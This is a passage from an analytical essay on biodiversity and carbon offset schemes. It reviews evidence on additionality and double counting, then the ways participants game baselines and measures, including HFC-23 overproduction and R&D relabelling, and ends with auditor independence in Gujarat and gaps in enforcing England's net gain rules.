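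Wetland banks in the United States have a much better record on additionality. *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses* (Inkinen, Coria and colleagues, 2023) compared 400 banks with 141 sites whose owners had applied to open a bank and then withdrawn, for example because of an ownership dispute or because the plans would have affected neighbouring land. Both groups wanted to take part, so the comparison deals well with self-selection. Satellite and aerial images showed about 20,000 acres of new wetland at the banks. The researchers attributed between 15,900 and 19,080 acres to the scheme, depending on the method, so roughly 80% to 95% of the gain was additional. This is plausible because farmers rarely flood productive fields without being paid.

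The programme still lost wetland. Inkinen and colleagues estimate a net loss of either 893 or 1,285 acres a year between 2012 and 2020, again depending on the method. Maron and colleagues use a figure of about 1,600 acres a year, which comes from an earlier version of that study, from 2022. The exchange rules cause the loss because they let banks earn credits for improving existing wetlands, so a developer can fill in one acre and pay for work on another that was already wet. Banks tend to choose this option where farmland is expensive. Inkinen and colleagues calculate that regulators could have roughly eliminated the net loss by requiring twice as many credits for each acre lost.

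Improved wetlands may hold more water or support more birds, so a loss of area isn't necessarily a loss of everything wetlands do. But the estimates also assume that a new wetland works as well as the one it replaces, which is probably too generous. It also matters where wetlands are lost and replaced. *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, a study of wetland markets in Florida, estimates that offsets produced a net private gain of 2.4 billion dollars between 1995 and 2020. It also estimates that a tax tailored to local conditions would have prevented 1.6 billion dollars of new flood damage while keeping more than two-thirds of that gain.

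Banks for threatened species in California may have done harm. Sonter and colleagues, in *Quantifying habitat losses and gains made by U.S. Species Conservation Banks* (2019), compared land in 59 banks with similar land outside them between 2001 and 2011. The banks appeared to prevent the loss of 6.3% of their natural vegetation, but most of this was loss to development, which the developer would have had to compensate for anyway. Excluding those losses, the banks prevented the loss of 0.5%, or about 62 hectares. Farmland and developed land inside the banks returned to natural vegetation much less often than similar land outside, and the researchers estimate that another 1,424 hectares would have recovered if the banks had not existed.

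Some banks may keep farmland on purpose, because species such as Swainson's hawk use it. Another possible reason is that landowners elsewhere could get money from other restoration programmes that the banks didn't qualify for, because the banks had to produce gains of their own. If so, a rule meant to ensure additionality may have stopped habitat from recovering. But if those programmes had fixed budgets, they would have restored other land instead, and California as a whole may have lost little. The estimate relies on only 192 one-hectare samples and ranges from 743 to 2,075 hectares, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

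The Ambatovy mine in Madagascar is the clearest success. Devenish and colleagues (2022) found that its offsets were on track to prevent as much deforestation as the mine had caused. The whole gain came from averting loss, an approach that had no detectable effect in Victoria. At Ambatovy, however, people were clearing the surrounding forest quickly, so protecting forest could prevent losses. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues add that the mine had plenty of money, lenders who set environmental conditions and a way of calculating gains and losses that suited the site, whereas a state-wide scheme has to use simple rules for thousands of different places. The result covers only the area of forest, and nobody could assess whether the mine had made up for its harm to the many species that live there.

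An offset is therefore most likely to be additional when it pays for something that people in that place rarely do anyway. Around Ambatovy that meant leaving the forest standing, and on American farms it meant giving up cropland. In Victoria, by contrast, most owners of well-wooded land were already keeping their trees. The American wetlands show that a scheme's gains can be mostly additional and still not be enough.

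### Gains that someone has already promised

Sometimes a government has promised a gain before any developer offers to pay for it. Suppose it has pledged to protect 1,000 hectares of a threatened type of forest by 2030. A mining company then destroys 200 hectares of this forest and protects another 200 as an offset. If the government counts the company's land towards its pledge, it only needs to protect 800 hectares more. The total protected is 1,000 hectares with or without the offset, so the company has saved the government some money but has not made up for the forest it destroyed.

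This double counting is tempting because the land really is protected and both parties can cite it. Maron and colleagues note that offset sites can qualify for international targets on protected land, but warn that counting them can have perverse effects. To keep both promises, a government would have to protect 1,000 hectares in addition to the offsets.

The government could object that it was never going to meet its pledge, in which case the company's 200 hectares might be a real gain. This may well be true, since governments often miss environmental targets. But accepting the argument would reward the government for its own failure, as with unenforced offset laws.

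Private organisations also have conservation commitments. The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation charity, sold carbon credits for not logging a forest that turned out to be a bird refuge. The Massachusetts Audubon Society sold credits for 9,700 acres that it was almost certainly going to conserve anyway. According to Salzman and Weisbach, California's regulator approved the Audubon credits because the society could legally have logged the land. A regulator can check what the law allows much more easily than what an organisation intends, but a conservation group's legal right to log its land is weak evidence that it plans to.

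Carbon certifiers commonly refuse credit for anything the law already requires. This rules out the most obvious double counting, but it also gives people who sell credits from existing projects a reason to oppose new environmental laws that would make those projects ineligible.

### Do other policies get away with more?

Defenders of offsets point out that most conservation has modest effects. In studies that Maron and colleagues cite, protected areas prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years in Costa Rica and on 10.5% over 30 years in Queensland. Schemes that pay landholders to look after nature have had mixed results, and some careful evaluations found no effect on forest cover. Credits for protecting forests to store carbon often deliver at least 75% less than their sellers claim, but this is because the sellers claim too much, since the protection itself works about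 as well as an ordinary protected area.

The modest record of other conservation measures is a good defence of offsets as conservation, but it doesn't show that offsets compensate for the forest cleared. An offset that prevented the loss of a tenth of its forest over 30 years would have to protect about ten hectares for each hectare cleared, and it would still take 30 years to make up for the loss. So that record is a reason to require much larger offsets.

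In a more ambitious defence of carbon offsets, Salzman and Weisbach argue that additionality is a problem for every subsidy, but that most subsidies don't have to pass the test that offsets do. For example, an American tax credit for low-income housing has helped to finance about 3 million homes. Developers would have built some of them anyway, but they don't have to prove that any particular building depended on the credit. Medicare, which costs 1.2 trillion dollars a year, pays for the healthcare of many older people who could have afforded insurance. Economists and tax lawyers use other names for the problem, such as "windfalls" and "buying the base", so people may not recognise it.

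Salzman and Weisbach don't think carbon offsets are a special case, even though an offset lets someone pollute. Suppose the law caps a group of factories at 100 tonnes of emissions, but allows 105 if someone else cuts 5. If that cut would have happened anyway, the offset has raised total emissions by 5 tonnes. But the housing programme also has a limited number of credits, and if one goes to a building that didn't need it, a family may go without a home. In both cases, they say, the public gets less of what it wanted.

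Salzman and Weisbach are right that wasted subsidies have victims, and people probably worry too little about this. But a wasted housing credit doesn't give anyone permission to demolish a home. If every credit did, a programme that wasted many of them would reduce the number of homes, and few people would accept that as ordinary inefficiency. Their closest example is a developer who gentrifies a poor neighbourhood and claims that subsidised flats have "offset" the damage, but that developer doesn't need the credit to build. So the double standard is mostly justified when a credit permits harm, and much harder to justify when the credit is only a payment.

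Their practical advice is sounder. They don't suggest ignoring additionality in carbon markets, because then almost any forest owner could claim to be storing carbon and the market would fill with worthless credits. But proving additionality case by case is expensive and often fails. One estimate from about a decade ago put the full cost of insuring, monitoring and certifying forest carbon projects at 30% to 270% of their income.

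Other programmes use rougher methods. Medicaid, which insures poor Americans, uses low income as a sign that someone couldn't have bought health insurance. The American tax credit for research and development pays only for spending above a base amount, although critics found an early version complicated and thought it often discouraged investment. A scheme can also use ratios. A regulator that expects half of all offsets to be non-additional can require two tonnes of reductions for each tonne a company emits. This could protect the public even when a credit permits harm, if the regulator's estimate is about right.

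### Lists of eligible projects and partial credit

In carbon markets, the usual test is whether a project would be profitable enough to go ahead without credits. Suppose investors in wind farms want a return of at least 8%. A wind farm that would earn 7% without credits and 9% with them is additional, because investors would fund it only with the credits. A wind farm that would earn 8.5% without credits is not additional, because it would be built anyway. The developer knows the figures much better than the regulator, and has a reason to tell investors that the return is high and the regulator that it is low. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that gave credits to projects in developing countries, regulators accepted 94% of the Chinese wind farms that applied.

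Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues (2025), in *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets*, propose that regulators list the types of project eligible in each country, rather than judge projects one at a time, and update the lists as laws and markets change. Every project of a listed type would qualify automatically but receive only part of the credit. If about half of a country's wind farms are additional, each might get 5 credits for every 10 tonnes it saves, and the regulator wouldn't need to know which ones are additional.

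The researchers tested this on simulated projects that resembled 1,614 real Chinese wind farms. They assumed that half were additional and that regulators judging individual cases were too lenient. With lists and half credit, emissions fell by about 10,000 more tonnes a year per project, while credit sales fell by about 486,000 dollars. The best results came from giving slightly less credit than the true share of additional projects.

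Case-by-case judgement did better than lists if regulators were accurate and unbiased and the rate of partial credit was badly wrong. Lists also lost their advantage when the projects on them differed too much. New technologies have little past data, so regulators would have to rely on experts to set the rate.

The simulation shows that partial credit works if the regulator knows roughly how many projects are additional. Ruan and colleagues based their figure of 50% on research into Indian wind farms. The share is hard to find out, but estimating one average for a large group is easier than judging what each of hundreds of developers would have done. Researchers can also check the average later by comparing the group with similar projects that got no credits, and regulators can then correct the rate.

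However, partial credit can make self-selection worse. Suppose 100 projects each save one tonne and half of them are additional. At half credit, the regulator issues 50 credits for 50 tonnes of real savings. But the additional projects depend on the money, so they are the most likely to drop out when they get less of it. If 20 of them leave, the regulator issues 40 credits for only 30 tonnes of real savings. It could cut the rate again, but then more additional projects might leave. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate makes some additional projects unattractive.

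Newlin and Moffa (2025), in *Partial Additionality*, also want to discount credits, but for a different reason. Many renewable energy projects earn most of their money by selling electricity and only a little from credits, yet they receive credits for all the emissions they avoid. Newlin and Moffa think such projects should get fewer credits. But the share of income that comes from credits is a poor guide to additionality, even if it seems odd to attribute the whole result to a small payment. For a dam that gets 5% of its income from credits, all the avoided emissions are additional if nobody would have built it without that 5%, and none are if it would have been built anyway.

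A biodiversity scheme could use lists too. Based on Victoria's results, it might give very little credit for protecting land that is already well wooded, and more for regrowth or for turning farmland into habitat. But averages work better for carbon than for wildlife. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so an unexpectedly good project in one country can make up for a useless one in another. A surplus of common woodland can't replace a rare orchid that a developer has destroyed, even if the scheme has issued the right number of credits overall.

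## How participants manipulate baselines and measures

Gaming means changing a forecast, a measurement or one's own behaviour to earn more credit or owe less. It differs from honest error, such as an assessor overestimating the threat to a wood, which can also lead a scheme to issue too many credits. Gaming may be legal, since a landholder or company can often game a scheme by following its rules exactly. It is easiest where the scheme uses a self-set reference point, which is a crediting baseline that the credited party chooses, reports or can alter by its own conduct.

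Manipulation and honest error can be hard to tell apart. Honest errors should sometimes favour the developer and sometimes not, so it is suspicious if nearly all of them do. But assessors may share a bias, or officials may have written a bad assumption into the rules, which would also skew the errors. People's behaviour when the incentive changes is better evidence. If a factory's waste rises as soon as waste starts to earn money, an honest mistake is a poor explanation. Even then, researchers can't see motives. Anja Kollmuss, who studied Russian factories where this happened, says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*: "As researchers we can not prove the fraud".

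### Four perverse incentives

A perverse incentive rewards people for worsening the problem a policy is supposed to solve. *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (Gordon, Bull and colleagues, 2015) identifies four that could arise even from soundly designed offset policies. *Biodiversity offsetting*, a British Ecological Society (BES) summary, explains how they would work.

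| Perverse incentive | How it could arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenching or worsening the decline of biodiversity | A steeper assumed decline makes averted loss worth more | Researchers have observed exaggerated declines in several schemes, but not shown that anyone exaggerated on purpose |
| Cutting back other conservation | Land that is already protected or recovering has less averted loss to sell | Argued |
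| Drawing volunteers away from other conservation work | Volunteers help with offsets that a developer has to provide anyway | Volunteers have worked on Australian offsets, but the effect on other volunteering is only argued |
| Giving the public false confidence | Developers and governments advertise offsets as gains when they only balance a loss | Argued |

The incentives with little evidence may still matter. To show that a government cut its conservation work because of offsets, a researcher would need to know what it would have spent without them. A baseline is easier to check because researchers can compare the assumed decline with measured losses. According to BES, the 2015 paper treats the four incentives as risks to manage rather than reasons to abandon offsets. Its main remedy is to tie crediting baselines to measured trends in biodiversity.

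### Predicting a worse future

A developer gains if the regulator believes that the habitat to be destroyed would have deteriorated anyway. Pannell Discussions measures the damage by adding up the habitat's expected value in each year it would have existed. Suppose a site holds 10 habitat units and the regulator counts the damage over 20 years. If the site would have declined steadily to 8 units, its average value would have been 9, and the damage is 9 × 20 = 180 unit-years. If the developer persuades the regulator that weeds would have steadily reduced the site to 2 units, the average falls to 6 and the damage to 120 unit-years. This forecast reduces the offset the developer must provide by a third, and nobody will be able to check it because the site will be gone.

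A pessimistic forecast of what would happen to the offset site without protection gives the landholder more credits to sell and lets the developer secure less land. Neither has a reason to challenge the forecast, so the regulator has to.

The large overstatements of averted loss in Australia show how much such forecasts can be worth, but they are weaker evidence of gaming. Officials had built many of the assumptions into their schemes, so a developer could benefit from them without making any claim itself. Developers may have influenced the officials, however. Maron and colleagues note that governments consult developers heavily when designing offset policies, and that affected industries tend to organise against any policy that would charge them the full cost of the damage.

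Pannell Discussions suggests that regulators set a maximum rate of decline that developers can claim, based on similar places, perhaps using an uncleared reference site in the same region. A reference site is particularly useful because people can still inspect it after the developer has cleared the land. A maximum is simpler, but developers would probably all claim it, so it would have to be close to the average rate, not the worst case.

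Requiring a little extra compensation is less effective. South Australia's scheme aims for benefits 10% greater than the damage. In the example above, that would raise the debt under the false forecast from 120 to 132 unit-years, still below the real damage of 180.

### Degrading a site before anyone measures it

A fixed baseline requires no forecast, but a landowner can still change the site before the assessor measures it. If a developer first cleared the scrub and sprayed the meadow, cutting its site from 10 biodiversity units to 4, England's 10% rule would require only 4.4 units after construction instead of 11.

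English law tries to stop people from damaging a site to lower its baseline. *Pre-development biodiversity value*, a provision of the planning legislation, sets the baseline at the site's value immediately before the damage if a person lowered that value on or after 30 January 2020 without planning permission or another recognised permission. The requirement for a 10% gain only took effect in February 2024, so the rule also covers landowners who cleared their land early in anticipation of it. The provision refers to "a person", so a developer apparently can't avoid it by buying land that the previous owner has already cleared.

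*Biodiversity net gain*, the British government's planning guidance for England, describes a similar rule for work done under an existing planning permission. If that work lowered the site's biodiversity value after 25 August 2023, the baseline is its value before the work. Applicants must declare any such damage, say when it happened, and provide evidence of what was there before.

The evidence may be poor, especially if the owner has just bulldozed the site. The planning authority must then use the highest value that the evidence reasonably supports. This is a good rule because it makes destroying evidence risky. If old photographs suggest that a field was worth between 5 and 9 units, the developer has to start from 9, so an honest developer has a reason to survey the land before disturbing it.

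The rule has gaps. If an owner cleared a site in 2019, its baseline is the cleared state. Aerial photographs can show that a wood has disappeared, but they may not show that a meadow used to be full of orchids. The law also refers to "activities", which might not cover an owner who simply stops mowing a meadow and lets brambles take over. The fixed baseline still contains a small counterfactual, because the rule applies only if the activities left the site's value lower than it would otherwise have been. It is unclear how often developers degraded sites before the rule, or how many still benefit from doing so.

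A developer might also try to avoid measurement by claiming an exemption. Developments are exempt if they affect no priority habitat, less than 25 square metres of other habitat and less than 5 metres of hedgerow or similar features. The guidance tells planning authorities to look carefully at such claims for substantial building work, and warns that several small impacts on one site can together exceed the limit.

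### Choosing a favourable measure

Even when habitat is measured accurately, a developer can benefit if the rules let it replace a rare type with a common one. Suppose a developer wants to build on a rare type of grassland, and credits for that grassland cost 100,000 dollars each because few landholders have any. Credits for ordinary woodland cost 20,000 dollars. If the regulator treats the two as equivalent, the developer will buy the woodland credits. The total number of units stays the same, but there is less of the rare grassland, and the developer has lost most of its financial reason to build elsewhere.

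*The hidden biodiversity risks of increasing flexibility in biodiversity offset trades* (zu Ermgassen, Maron and colleagues, 2020) describes how rules of this kind have loosened in Australia. New South Wales first required developers to replace like with like, but since 2017 they have been able to pay into a government-run trust instead. The trust is supposed to prefer similar habitat in the same region, but it can legally buy any habitat anywhere in the state. Victoria weakened its goal from net gain to no net loss. Since 2013, its ordinary offsets have not had to be the same type of vegetation, but they must be in the same district or catchment area and have at least 80% of the damaged site's strategic biodiversity value. Offsets for threatened species must still be like for like, but can be anywhere in Victoria.

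Because the rules themselves changed, no individual developer had to cheat. Industry wanted these changes or similar ones. The Minerals Council of Australia, for example, had argued for looser like-for-like requirements. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, and the examples show what the rules now allow more clearly than how much rare habitat has disappeared as a result.

There are also legitimate reasons for flexibility. If credits are too hard to find, nobody trades, and England's offset pilot between 2012 and 2014 produced no trades. A developer who damages a common habitat might do more good by paying for a rarer one. In China's Yellow River Delta, replacing every type of lost wetland required offsets in neighbouring regions. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues accept that flexibility is sometimes justified, but they think it is dangerous where regulators are weak. They also argue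 that high credit prices are often useful because developers can see from them that a habitat is scarce. They would rather increase supply by recruiting more landholders and making policy more predictable.

Regulators can also limit the choice of measure directly. *Should We Be Wary of Mitigation Banking?* (Levrel, Scemama and Vaissière, 2017) describes the controls on wetland banks in Florida. Federal regulators there divide credits into eight wetland types and restrict each bank to a service area based on river basins. The same scoring method must be used for the credits a developer owes and the credits a bank receives, so neither side can pick the method that suits it. Even with these controls, banks can be far from the damage they offset. The average distance was 37 kilometres and seemed to be increasing, so people near the damaged wetland may get little from its replacement.

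### Creating harm in order to be paid for stopping it

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from carbon markets, specifically from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23. Over 20 years, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). A factory that destroyed one tonne could therefore earn roughly 12,000 credits, worth 240,000 euros at the 2008 price of about 20 euros each. Destroying the gas cost less than 1 euro per credit, or under 12,000 euros in total, so a factory could profit by deliberately producing more of it to destroy.

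Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Their 2015 study, as reported in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, found that waste production rose to unprecedented levels once the plants could profit from it. One plant that made SF6 for sale used to produce about 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes of useful gas. After it began to earn credits, it produced 16.9 tonnes of waste for the same amount. The plants' useful output did not rise to match, so higher demand can't explain the extra waste. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. The four Russian plants in the study had earned 54 million in total, so more than half were probably excess.

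The extra gas did little direct damage because the factories destroyed it, but the credits they earned for destroying it did harm. Making and then destroying an unnecessary tonne of the gas doesn't help the atmosphere, yet it lets the buyers of the credits emit about 12,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Three of the four Russian plants originally had safeguards against this, but these were removed, and the fourth never had any. The scheme, called Joint Implementation, let host countries approve their own projects, and 97% of credits came through this route without international oversight. Russia had little reason to be strict. A country that sold a reduction couldn't count it towards its own climate target, but Russian industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union collapsed that Russia could easily meet its target without it. More than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, which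 was in a similar position, raised serious concerns, whereas Yeo reports that 97% of Germany's credits rated well. Across the whole scheme, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of credits were unlikely to be additional.

Factories in developing countries behaved similarly under the Clean Development Mechanism. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. Honest error seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

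The usual countermeasure is a benchmark, which limits how much waste can earn credits. If the regulator credits at most 2 tonnes of waste per 100 tonnes of product, a plant that produces 16.9 tonnes per 100 earns no credits for the other 14.9. The regulator also has to limit the amount of product that counts, or the plant could make extra refrigerant to generate more waste that earns credits.

A strict benchmark might compensate for some earlier gaming. The think tank Resources for the Future studied 12 HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico, as described in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Some plants had increased production while regulators were setting their baselines and later received too many credits. Other plants had strict baselines and got credit for less gas than they destroyed. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the projects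 may have had little effect on total emissions. This is a defence of the projects overall, though not of the plants that inflated their baselines. The researchers doubted that the result would apply widely. Destroying HFC-23 was so cheap that factories stayed in the scheme even when they were underpaid, whereas a landholder with a small profit margin would probably leave.

### Relabelling existing activity

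A company may be able to meet a requirement by relabelling what it already does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied InnoCom, a programme that gives a lower tax rate to firms that spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, large firms had to spend at least 3% of their sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and small firms 6%. Firms that qualified paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%.

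Suppose a medium-sized firm with sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million spends 3 million on research, which is 1 million short of the threshold. If it reclassifies 1 million yuan of office salaries and travel as research, its tax bill falls from 2.5 million to 1.5 million, even though it has done no additional research.

Many firms reported R&D spending just above the threshold for their size, which was 3%, 4% or 6%, and did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before 2008, and began to cluster at 3% only after a reform took those rates away. The tax break therefore very likely caused the clustering, but firms could have reached the threshold by doing more research.

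Chinese accounts include R&D in administrative spending, so Chen and colleagues checked whether firms had relabelled other administrative spending as R&D. This other spending dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. It was 1.3% for medium firms and 1.4% for small firms. Using a model of firms' choices, the researchers estimated that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled.

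That figure depends on the model, and some of the drop could have more innocent explanations. Firms might have moved money from administration into real research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked. But neither explains well why the drop occurs exactly at the threshold. The policy also wasn't a complete failure, since by the same estimate about three-quarters of the reported research was real.

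Firms don't seem to have manipulated their sales figures, although understating sales would also have helped them reach the threshold. The tax authorities could compare sales with invoices from a firm's business partners, and managers wanted their sales to look good. No outsider kept a similar record of whether an employee's salary was for research or for office work. A credit that paid AI companies for research they described as safety work would have the same problem.

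Officials can audit firms to catch this kind of relabelling, but audits are expensive and the relabelling is hard to spot. Chen and colleagues find that when relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than a tax credit on every yuan of research. A threshold attracts fewer firms, so officials can check each one more thoroughly. It also gives firms just short of it a strong reason to cheat, so the advantage depends on officials doing those checks.

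### Withdrawing effort that used to be free

Credits can also lead people to delay useful work until they can be paid for it. Suppose a landholder plans to fence off a damaged stream at her own expense. If she does it before joining a credit scheme, the improvement becomes part of her baseline and she can't sell it, so she has a reason to wait until she has joined. Victoria's credits for past management at least reduced this incentive by rewarding work that landholders had already finished.

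Governments face a similar temptation on a larger scale. If officials turn a forest into a national park, its owners can no longer sell credits for protecting it, so a government that wants a busy offset market has a reason not to create the park. It might also cut its conservation budget and let developers' offsets fill the gap. *Interactions between biodiversity offsets and protected area commitments* (2016) proposes that governments keep separate accounts for land protected through offsets, so that they can't quietly count it towards conservation they have already promised. Florida directly prohibits creating a wetland bank on public land that an agency has already bought for conservation.

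Volunteers may be the easiest to exploit, because they mostly want to help nature and may not know who benefits. If they spend a weekend planting trees on an offset site, they save the developer money on labour but add no trees beyond those the law already required. They might otherwise have planted trees that nobody had to provide. A regulator could require developers to pay for all the work on an offset, but that would also turn away volunteers who would not have helped anywhere else, with no gain for conservation.

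### Whether offsets encourage or deter damage

If offsets are this easy to manipulate, they might lead to more destruction, because developers can buy permission cheaply. Critics call this a "licence to trash". Maron and colleagues cite some evidence for it: offsetting quickly became more common than avoiding damage in parts of Australia and North America. The studies in New South Wales and Florida that found no rise in ecological harm are evidence against it.

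The Florida result is less relevant than it sounds, because Levrel and colleagues studied the growth of wetland banks rather than the introduction of offsets, which the United States had already required for wetlands for decades. The growth of banks might have made permits easier to get by saving developers from having to find their own sites. But the number of permits to damage wetlands in Florida did not rise between 2008 and 2015, while banks were gaining market share nationally. Regulators refused 2.6% of applications in 2009 and 1.2% in 2015, which the researchers did not consider a significant change.

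Refusals were rare throughout, so the refusal rate is a weak measure of how strict regulators were. Florida's housing market had also collapsed shortly before, which could have kept the number of permits down regardless of the banks. Wetland area fell slightly faster in places that banks served, by 1.26% between 2001 and 2011 compared with 1.05% in the state as a whole. Towns were also growing faster in those places, so the banks may have opened where developers were already busy. The study is decent evidence against a large increase in damage, but it can't rule out a small one.

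There is better reason to think that offsets can deter damage when developers see the cost early enough. The developers who used software to compare the offset costs of different layouts produced much less harmful plans. Some of that improvement might have come from ordinary redesign, and developers could also use such software to find a layout that scores well without being much better for wildlife. But the finding is plausible given the price of credits. Levrel and colleagues report that a credit in Florida, which covers about 1.3 hectares on average, cost between 25,000 and 200,000 dollars, and one in New Jersey around 400,000. At those prices, moving a car park to avoid a marsh could easily pay for itself.

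Researchers may miss much of this deterrence. A developer who sees the likely cost of offsetting and chooses another site never applies for a permit, and so leaves no record of the damage it avoided. Offsets may therefore do more good than studies of offset sites suggest.

Manipulation is a problem even if it doesn't increase the number of permits. A regulator could approve the same 100 projects every year while each developer replaced less and less of what it destroyed. Manipulation also weakens the deterrent against destroying habitat, because a developer that can halve its offset bill with a pessimistic baseline forecast has half as much financial reason to move a planned car park off it.

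## What third-party certifiers can and cannot vouch for

Regulators rarely have enough staff to check every forecast and habitat score, so they rely on certifiers to catch manipulation and mistakes. A certifier might attest that the credited party followed a procedure, that an outcome occurred, or that the credit caused the outcome. Most certifiers check only procedures and, sometimes, outcomes, but buyers can easily take a certificate to mean all three.

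Suppose a landholder in a dry district agrees to keep her sheep off 50 hectares of thin scrub so that woodland can grow back. The next ten years are unusually wet, and tree cover rises from 10% to 30%. A certifier visits, finds the fences intact and measures the trees on aerial photographs. It can attest that she followed the management plan and that the woodland grew. But if tree cover rose just as much on neighbouring farms that were still grazed, the rain caused the increase and the credit made no difference.

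Something similar seems to have happened in Australia's carbon credit scheme. Its most popular type of project pays landholders to let native forest regenerate, largely by controlling grazing, and the government has committed to buy more than 1.5 billion dollars' worth of these credits. *Five rules for scientifically-credible nature markets* (zu Ermgassen, Swinfield and colleagues) cites analyses that attribute most of the change in tree cover to rainfall. The regulator also accepted sites that already had many mature trees, although the law reserves these credits for cleared land without them.

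Biodiversity certifiers often attest to even less. Traditional offset markets issue credits for a forecast improvement, and nobody has to monitor whether it happens. When someone does measure an outcome, it may not be the one the public cares about. England's habitat score doesn't correlate with the number or variety of insects and other invertebrates, so a certifier could correctly confirm a 10% gain in habitat units on a site that has lost half its beetles.

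A certifier needs a comparison to attest that a credit caused a gain. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues propose presuming that gains are not additional, and releasing credits only after someone has compared the project with similar land outside the scheme. They say that researchers can now do this cheaply where satellites can measure the result. This rule would be a large improvement, although sellers would have to wait longer for their money. But satellite data don't show what owners intended, so they can't rule out self-selection. Even a careful certifier could therefore only estimate an average for a group of projects, and couldn't confirm what any one landholder would have done otherwise.

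### When the audited company hires the auditor

A certifier may also vouch for a false claim that it could easily have checked. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors gain customers by being known as lenient. Companies hire their own auditors for financial accounts, food safety and carbon offsets.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an audit every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper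 one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed the audits of the other 233 in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
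- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also backchecked some factories under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust from boilers), auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, but only 19% of the backcheck readings fell there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

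The new arrangement cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so it is unlikely that the trial merely attracted more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories.

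The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, since a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Some false reporting continued, and about 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit in a typical year.

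Checking more often did much less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report by the same researchers for one of the trial's funders, describes raising government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers think this is because penalties came several steps after an inspection.

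A government could use the Gujarat reforms to improve the certification of offsets, but only for claims that someone can check. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later, and a second ecologist can re-score a meadow. But nobody can observe whether a farmer would have cleared a wood without the credit, so the government can't pay assessors a bonus for judging that accurately.

### Gains that nobody checks in England

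According to *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview* (Duffus, 2025), England's net gain system requires a legal agreement and an entry on a public register for habitat gains outside the development site. Gains on the site need these only if they are "significant", so smaller ones may leave no record.

For *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies* (2023), Rampling and colleagues collected the plans for all major developments between 2020 and 2022 in six council areas that adopted the net gain policy early. They estimated that 27% of all habitat units were at high risk of not appearing. These units were for better-quality habitat that developers had promised on their own sites, where councils were unlikely to monitor it or enforce the promise.

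A shortfall of this size could easily eliminate the gain. Suppose a group of sites starts with 100 units and the developers promise 110. About 30 of the 110 would be in the high-risk category, and if a third of those never appeared, the promised 10% gain would be gone. An earlier thesis, *Hard questions, concrete solutions* (Zu Ermgassen, 2022), was more pessimistic and concluded that most of the policy's benefits would be unenforceable. Rampling and colleagues counted only the better habitats, which may explain some of the difference.

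Councils also missed mistakes that required no fieldwork to find. Rampling and colleagues found the same simple error in the calculations of 21% of applications, and councils approved half of these. This probably reflects understaffing more than unwillingness. The Construction Index reported in *Watchdog spots flaws in biodiversity net gain enforcement* that the environment department gave councils no extra money specifically for checking gains on developers' own sites. The department expected councils to raise money from legal agreements instead, and did not plan to monitor their enforcement centrally. Soon after the scheme began, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, listed enforcement among the scheme's main risks in *Risks to the long term effectiveness of new biodiversity net gain scheme*.

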